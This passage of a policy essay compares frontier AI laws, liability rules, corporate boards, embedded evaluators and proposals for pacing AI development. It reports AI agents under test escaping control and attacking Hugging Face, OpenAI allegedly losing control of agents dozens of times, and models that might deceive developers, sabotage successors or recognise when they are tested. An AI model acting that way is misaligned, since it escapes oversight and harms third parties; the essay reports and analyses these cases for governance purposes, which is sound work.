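| Computing power used in training | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue needed for full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, document it | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model | As in California, plus registration | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
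| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Starting date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

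The starting date for California comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the one for New York from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and those for Illinois from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The penalties differ far more than the duties. A developer earning $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, could be fined up to $1.2 billion in Europe. California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York had planned fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to the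 Daily Herald.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires developers to publish information that they give directly to regulators in Europe. All three states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. This makes promises that used to be voluntary legally enforceable, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that developers will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

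The reporting duties also have a gap. The states define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is hurt, the harm reaches that scale, or the model deceived the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody has reported injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, so SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company in that way.

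### One model, three companies

Suppose Company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Company B modifies it, and Company C uses B's version to rank job applicants.

A's model is above the European threshold, so A must notify the European Commission within two weeks, look for dangerous abilities in the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. It must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do.

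B's duties depend on how much computing power it uses to modify the model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Here the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that, so it would leave B with none of the duties of a model provider.

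This test is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little training. B could do that, stay far below the computing threshold, and still pass on a more dangerous model than the one A released.

C's duties depend on how it uses the model. Kierans and colleagues give ranking job candidates as an example of a "high-risk" use, for which the AI Act has separate rules on matters such as human oversight. Those rules would not apply if C used the model to write advertising slogans instead.

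The California and New York laws place even more of the burden on the first company. They count a company as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, so a company that lightly modifies someone else's model doesn't qualify. C would therefore have no duties under either law, and A would have none because its model is too small.

### Open weights and near misses of the threshold

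European law exempts developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, including the technical documents that other developers prepare for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that published the weights of a frontier model would therefore have the same duties to test it and reduce its risks as a company that kept its weights secret.

The state laws contain no exemption for open weights. They define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. A developer that publishes weights must report on the model, but it has no duty to track what others do with their copies. Aguirre proposes that regulators assume people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. On that assumption, a developer should test the model without its safeguards before publishing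 the weights.

The European Commission can designate a company's model even if it falls just below the threshold. In the three states, a developer that trains with slightly less than 10^26 operations has none of these duties, however capable its model is. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and that new legislation might then be needed. From 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

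A revenue test can also miss developers of highly capable models. A start-up might raise $30 billion and train one of the world's most capable models without having any sales. California would still require it to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a safety framework, and because SB 53's $1 million penalty applies only to large developers, the state might have to use another law to punish it for violations.

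### Carelessness and strict liability

None of the three state laws gives people harmed a new right to sue over a breach of its safety rules. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, usually for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care.

The legal standard of reasonable care can be stricter than common practice. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. Likewise, a developer can't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals test no better. If one company shows that a cheap safeguard works, every rival that leaves it out becomes easier to sue, so competition to be safer can raise the legal standard as well as the voluntary one.

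The victim of an AI accident may struggle to prove which precaution was missing, since the company holds the evidence and even its engineers may not know why the model acted as it did. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and to keeping wild animals. They also apply a version of it to defective products.

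### Who pays when someone can't?

Suppose an AI system causes a $10 billion loss, and a court finds the original developer 50 per cent at fault, a company that modified the model 30 per cent and the company that deployed it 20 per cent. The developer has plenty of money, but the other two have only $100 million each.

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share of the victims' loss. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole loss from any one of the companies, which then divide the cost among themselves.

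| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 50% | $5 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Modifier | 30% | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Deployer | 20% | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Victims receive | | $5.2 billion | $10 billion |

The two small companies pay the same amount under either rule. The rule determines whether the victims or the developer bears the $4.8 billion those companies can't pay. If the developer bears it, it could sue the small companies for their shares of the damages, but they would have nothing left.

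If the developer had taken reasonable care, all the fault would lie with the other two companies. Under a negligence rule, victims would recover only $0.2 billion of their $10 billion loss, whether liability was joint or several. Strict liability would let them collect the rest from the developer if the court found that its model had helped cause the loss.

Many legal systems mix these rules. In California, for example, people at fault for the same injury are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only their own share for pain and suffering.

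Joint liability gives a developer a reason to check who modifies its models and whether they have insurance. A developer that publishes its weights can't make these checks, so joint liability would be hardest on open release, a strategy Zuckerberg has defended. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks a developer should answer for what strangers do with weights it chose to publish.

### The nuclear precedent

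Nuclear law avoids much of this argument by deciding in advance who pays for an accident. Under the main international conventions, victims claim against the plant's operator, even if a supplier made the faulty part, and they don't have to prove carelessness. The operator must carry insurance, and many countries cap what it owes.

The United States gets a similar result by having the nuclear operator's insurance cover anyone else who is liable. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps total liability at the maximum insurance the nuclear industry can obtain. Each large plant buys a policy of about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants, a reason AI developers mostly lack.

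Kierans and colleagues compare AI developers to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm done by third parties if their own security was inadequate. By analogy, a developer that failed to protect its model's weights would be liable for harm done with them after they were stolen. They also warn that capping liability does not limit the damage.

A nuclear reactor is in one place and has one operator, but three companies might claim or deny that role for an AI model. In the $10 billion case, victims could recover everything if the law directed all claims to the original developer, but only $0.1 billion if it directed them to the deployer, unless the deployer also had to carry insurance. Lawmakers copying the nuclear rule would first have to decide which company is the operator, and a model with published weights may have thousands of users with no connection to the developer.

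### Lawsuits in 2026

Most of the 2026 cases concern people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed, but one concerns a developer's internal tests. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and breach of the Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on general law that predates SB 53. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

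According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has found. The tugboat case suggests that pointing to other laboratories is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, although it may be a good reason to investigate them too. No court has yet tested the allegations.

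Florida sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT to the public. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) says the claims include negligence and strict liability, and that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. If the court accepts strict liability for software, companies that fine-tune a model or build it into their own products could also become defendants, because product liability law has long covered component makers and distributors of finished goods.

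Before product liability law can divide responsibility among a chatbot's developers, courts must treat the chatbot as a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in twelve cases that a San Francisco court joined in February, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a judge had already allowed product claims against the company because they concerned its chatbot's design. She also let the family suing the company pursue claims against Google, which they accused of supplying part of the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury divided the blame between the companies.

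In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a user, her former boyfriend, while he stalked her. According to the complaint, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automated system closed his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", but an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Developers that monitor their users may learn enough to become liable, while a developer that has published its weights can't see how people use the model on their own computers. Courts could correct that imbalance by asking what a careful developer would have found out.

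### Four positions on liability

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". He says that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from lawsuits, and he wants both new regulation and liability because he thinks neither is enough alone. His rule is fair to a careful developer, which would not have to pay for harm caused by a reckless modifier. In the worked case, though, it would leave victims $4.8 billion short and save the original developer the same amount. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would often be that developer. Legislators could cover much of the shortfall by requiring modifiers and deployers to carry insurance, if insurers would sell it to them.

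Gabriel Weil, a law professor, prefers strict liability to negligence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts in negligence cases tend to consider whether a company took some particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability would make the company account for every risk it creates, including those that no known precaution removes.

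Weil also wants punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, for near misses that could have been far worse. In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion stood to gain $2 billion from an early release that carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 trillion accident. The developer could not pay $4 trillion of that loss, which at those odds averages $4 billion. Suppose the release also has a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 million accident that reveals the same fault. If courts added $40 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's average cost would rise from about $1 billion to about $5 billion, which is more than its gain.

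This is an elegant solution to the problem of companies that can't pay for a catastrophe, but a court would have to know whether the chance of one was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, which nobody can yet calculate. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, and here they would be 400 times that loss.

Aguirre would go further than Weil for the most dangerous systems. Anyone who creates or operates an AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict, joint and several liability, and executives could face personal and sometimes criminal liability. He thinks fault will be too hard to trace through such complex systems, and that fines imposed after years of litigation will mean little to companies this rich. Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive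 or demonstrably controllable. Aguirre thinks legislators could do this quickly, since the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. He still doesn't think liability is the right tool for preventing large-scale harm, and wants regulators to take over that job.

Developers object that they can't control everything people do with a general-purpose tool. The Los Angeles Times quotes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI safety to road safety, which depended on better roads and traffic laws as well as better cars. The comparison supports sharing the work of prevention, but car makers are still liable when their brakes fail.

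One Illinois bill would protect developers much more than SB 315 does. A developer that met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol would be liable for "critical harms" only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. If the developer in the $10 billion case met those conditions and was merely careless, it would owe nothing, leaving victims with the $0.2 billion from the other two companies. New York's RAISE Act takes a milder approach. It leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible, but doesn't require a court to agree.

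### Harm beyond repayment

Japan did not cap nuclear operators' liability for accidents. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not cover the claims, so the government financed the compensation and took control of the company in 2012. Victims were paid because Japan still had a solvent government and working courts after the accident.

The damages from an AI catastrophe could be too large for any government to cover, or the catastrophe could destroy the courts that would hear the claims. Joint liability wouldn't help if every company involved was bankrupt, and executives could not be held personally liable if the catastrophe killed everyone. Insurance premiums and damages for near misses deter better because companies pay them before a catastrophe, but a catastrophe may come without a near miss first.

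The three American state laws impose modest duties on developers before any harm occurs. A developer that publishes a framework, follows it and reports honestly can train any model it likes under all three. Of the four laws compared here, only the EU's lets a regulator order a model off the market because of the risk it poses.

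## Boards, evaluators and regulators as checks on the decision

A company that obeys the American state laws still decides for itself whether to train a more capable model. Its board can overrule that decision, outside evaluators can report on it, and a regulator could be given the power to block it. The table lists these checks in order of how much control over the decision each gives to people outside the company.

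| Check | Who appoints it | What it can see | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Shareholders, a foundation or a trust | In principle, anything it asks for | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | What the company agrees to show | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company | Whatever they need to check its controls, if the company provides it | No |
| Regulator, as Amodei proposes | The government | Risk assessments, test results and evaluators' findings | Yes |

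A board can stop a model but is part of the company. Evaluators come from outside but can only report what they find.

### OpenAI's board and the return of Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

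OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere. The directors had also known little about what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the three directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board found that the old board had acted within its authority. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. So nobody knows what would have happened if the directors had stopped a dangerous model and published their evidence, though some of the staff might have sided with them.

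In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept only about a quarter of the shares but can appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also won a promise that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

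On paper, this arrangement is stronger than most companies have. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the change, so they would largely be checking themselves. A committee that halted an important release could also face the same threat from staff and investors as in 2023, with far more money at stake.

That same month, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have an independent panel of experts verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Under the terms they announced, the panel's verdict would end a revenue-sharing arrangement and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. The panel was therefore a way to settle a commercial dispute. It would meet only after OpenAI had built the system, and it had no say over whether anyone should use it.

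### Anthropic, Google and companies with a controlling founder

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds special shares that let it elect some of the directors. Anthropic designed the trust so that it could eventually choose a majority of the board. Anthropic also disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

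That exception matters more since the November 2026 listing, because the shareholders now include people who bought the stock only as an investment. They would need a very large majority to weaken the trust, and the founders' shares would make that majority harder to reach. Trustees who wanted to halt a model for a year would still have to expect the share price to fall, and perhaps lawsuits.

The trust's record is hard to judge from outside. It existed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but did not keep the promise in place. The trustees may have agreed with Karnofsky that the promise was a mistake, or they may have had only a right to be consulted.

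Google DeepMind has less independence than either company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more control over their technology. Google ended those talks in 2021 without agreeing. Hassabis now runs a division under Pichai, the chief executive, and Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, so others can overrule Hassabis if he argues for a delay. But Alphabet could afford a delay more easily than OpenAI could, because it earns so much from advertising.

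At Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the board can check decisions only as far as the controlling shareholder allows. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so the directors can advise him but can't remove him against his will. Musk has long had a similar majority at SpaceX. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September are supposed to have roughly the same access as an employee. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

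Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could sabotage its successor during that time. Much of the danger also depends on things a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors every use, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself.

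OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. What each group sees depends on its task. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check four claims:

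- Training did not reward models for working against OpenAI's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

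These are good terms for an outsider with no legal right to be there. Mowshowitz still thinks they fall short of what Altman promised, since an employee's access doesn't usually end after four months or depend on one research question. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October. That work produced METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which was new information for the public. But Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

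### Karpf and the bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that their monitoring works because it is backed by large fines. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to invite them back.

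Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's misleading accounts, more than banking after 2008. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

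Bank supervision suggests that the source of an evaluator's money matters less than who controls it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its funding from fees on those banks. The banks have to pay, and they can't choose a more lenient examiner or cut the budget of a strict one. A levy on frontier developers could fund evaluators in the same way. The evaluator METR instead relies on donations and takes no fees from AI companies, though it has used free computing credits from them.

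Penalties aren't enough either. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, and they had the power to act, but the Fed's own review concluded that they didn't force the bank to fix the problems quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that AI evaluators may likewise not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

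Karpf is right that evaluators who depend on an invitation can't stop a company that is determined to go ahead, but they can make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know the risks. Karpf wrote in September, when Amodei was offering evaluators as a voluntary step. By November, Amodei wanted a law requiring them at every frontier company. That would answer much of Karpf's objection if the law also let someone other than the company choose the evaluators.

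### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI and Huang of Nvidia. Nadella and the head of the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

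The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. The company should also bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. At Meta and SpaceX, the board committee would answer to a controlling shareholder who is also the chief executive.

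The accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law. American law already forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have certain controls. Karpf reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, argues it could be much more aggressive towards AI companies under its existing powers.

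The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when letting the four evaluators in. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as agreeing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That covers the danger from each company's models, but no signatory takes responsibility in the accord for the speed of the race between the companies.

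Under a June 2026 order, companies can also choto submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. A company that dislikes the results can still release the model unless officials use another law to stop it, as they did with export controls that summer.

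### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that would apply to frontier companies and turn much of this into an obligation. It has five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risk before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
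3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be officials or members of licensed private organisations.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set levels of capability and the safeguards required at each level, and would block models that reached a level without them.

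Amodei prefers the fifth part to a cap on computing power. He suggests the federal testing centre CAISSI as the agency but proposes no levels. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules.

Anthropic's CEO wants a law because he thinks voluntary restraint fails if even one company refuses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public, even if most of the others were completely safe. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse, and it applies as much to a careful company that makes a mistake as to a careless rival.

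Congress has passed none of this. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any such bill and thinks there are probably too few votes to override the veto.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the wait he recommends requiring by law.

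An invented example shows the effect of waiting periods of different lengths. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop a model with its current AI, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The company has just finished a new model. During a waiting period, its staff keep using the older one.

| Wait before a new model may help | Days to build the next model | Days to build the one after that | Total |
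|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 14 days | 67 | 37 | 104 |
| 60 days | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| 90 days | 105 | 60 | 165 |
| Nine months | 120 | 120 | 240 |

A wait of 90 days nearly doubles the time needed to build two more models, but research still speeds up. With a wait of nine months, the company builds both with today's AI, so its research doesn't speed up during that period. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI similarly criticized Amodei's proposed waits as "too fast". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei could answer that the agency would be free to lengthen the wait, but it would have to do so quickly, because in this example two generations of models arrive in under six months.

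### The AI Futures Project's options

The nine-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposes four ways for the American government to slow its own companies, and suggests starting with the simplest.

The government could enforce a temporary pause on improving frontier models by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. The pause would give officials time to prepare something better.

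Companies could then resume training under quotas. They might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Companies would be unlikely to use that share for secret capability research, because rivals could read the results.

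Instead of setting quotas, the government could limit which models companies use to automate their research, for instance by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This resembles Amodei's speed limit but is several times stricter. It would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

Their ideal option is a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. A company that made its models safer could then move faster. One example they give is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month. If a company ran exactly that risk every month, the chance of catastrophe over a year would be about 11 per cent. The choice of limit would therefore matter a great deal, as would the assessors' ability to measure the risk. Two of the project's own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued on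 the day of Amodei's essay that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

If they are right, quotas and waiting periods are safer than approvals, because an auditor can count processors and days without predicting what a model will do. Amodei's plan contains both kinds of rule, and its waiting period could work even if the agency in the plan were poor at judging risk.

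### OpenAI's position

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that would come in steps, with new safeguards before an AI passes each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also want common industry standards, so that companies that test for longer don't lose out to faster rivals. Diario TI points out that they give the government no specific role in this.

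A company can want both legal rules and industry standards without contradicting itself. But standards that the companies write themselves would leave the decision with the same few people. A company that broke them would face no penalty unless the others could impose one, which competition law makes difficult.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule an agreement to limit output illegal without considering whether it had benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release nothing new for three months, a prosecutor could describe that as three sellers restricting supply. Executives who join such a scheme can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

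Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. AI companies that said competition over AGI was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

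Antitrust law lets a company delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and it allows some cooperation between competitors. They may lobby the government together for a law that slows them all down, and they may usually agree on technical safety standards if these don't become a way to exclude rivals. The legal risk grows as they move from agreeing on how to test a model to agreeing on when to train one. Even a public offer to wait if others wait could look like an invitation to collude.

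Governments can remove most of this antitrust obstacle. If a statute imposes a waiting period, companies can comply without making an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt narrow safety agreements, and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A blanket exemption would be unwise, because companies allowed to agree on the pace of AI could also agree on prices or on keeping out a new competitor.

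### Would the biggest companies write the rules?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, thinks federal testing would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. In August he attacked a proposed body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, and said Amodei and Hassabis were both behind it. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that approvals would take years, China would win and the process would become "pure regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would control its regulator.

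The queue would probably be short, since only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a law could give the agency a deadline. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out and depends on details such as where the law sets its threshold. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, includes a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic counts any model trained with 10^25 operations as a frontier model, when the largest now use about 10^27. A threshold at 1 per cent of the largest models' compute could burden many smaller competitors. The states' threshold of 10^26 would cover fewer of them.

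Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI suggests testing Anthropic's intentions more directly, by having someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it. He likes the essay, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's fifth principle would let the government act much earlier. Until Anthropic responds to a bill based on the essay, the October draft is better evidence than the essay of what the company will accept.

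### Expertise, and power over the regulator

Hot Air also argues that hardly anyone outside Anthropic's circle has the skill to audit a frontier developer, so any outside evaluator will in practice be a friend of the company. The commentary exaggerates, but Karpf also describes AI safety as a very small world. Evaluators could be required to declare their investments and past employers, and to wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have assessed. An agency could also send a different team each year, so that none stayed long enough to become dependent on one company.

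Governments have some expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and Anthropic also works with CAISSI. Neither government body can easily match the salaries that Karpf describes, and an agency that had to approve every training run would need many more people. Licensing private testers would ease the staffing shortage, but it would bring back the problem of close ties between testers and developers.

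Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who would be able to switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Officials could block a company because it had criticised the president, or approve a dangerous model because its owner was an ally.

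Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would normally mean written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. The government already used export controls to stop models in the summer of 2026, though Congress didn't write that law to judge AI safety. A dedicated statute could therefore limit officials as well as empower them.

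Regulators' discretion depends on the kind of rule. Lifland and colleagues admit that their preferred limit on risk is less robust than the simpler options if the government is malicious or incompetent, because risk assessment is subjective. A fixed 90-day wait gives officials little discretion to abuse, but it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

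## International agreements, bans and citizens' assemblies

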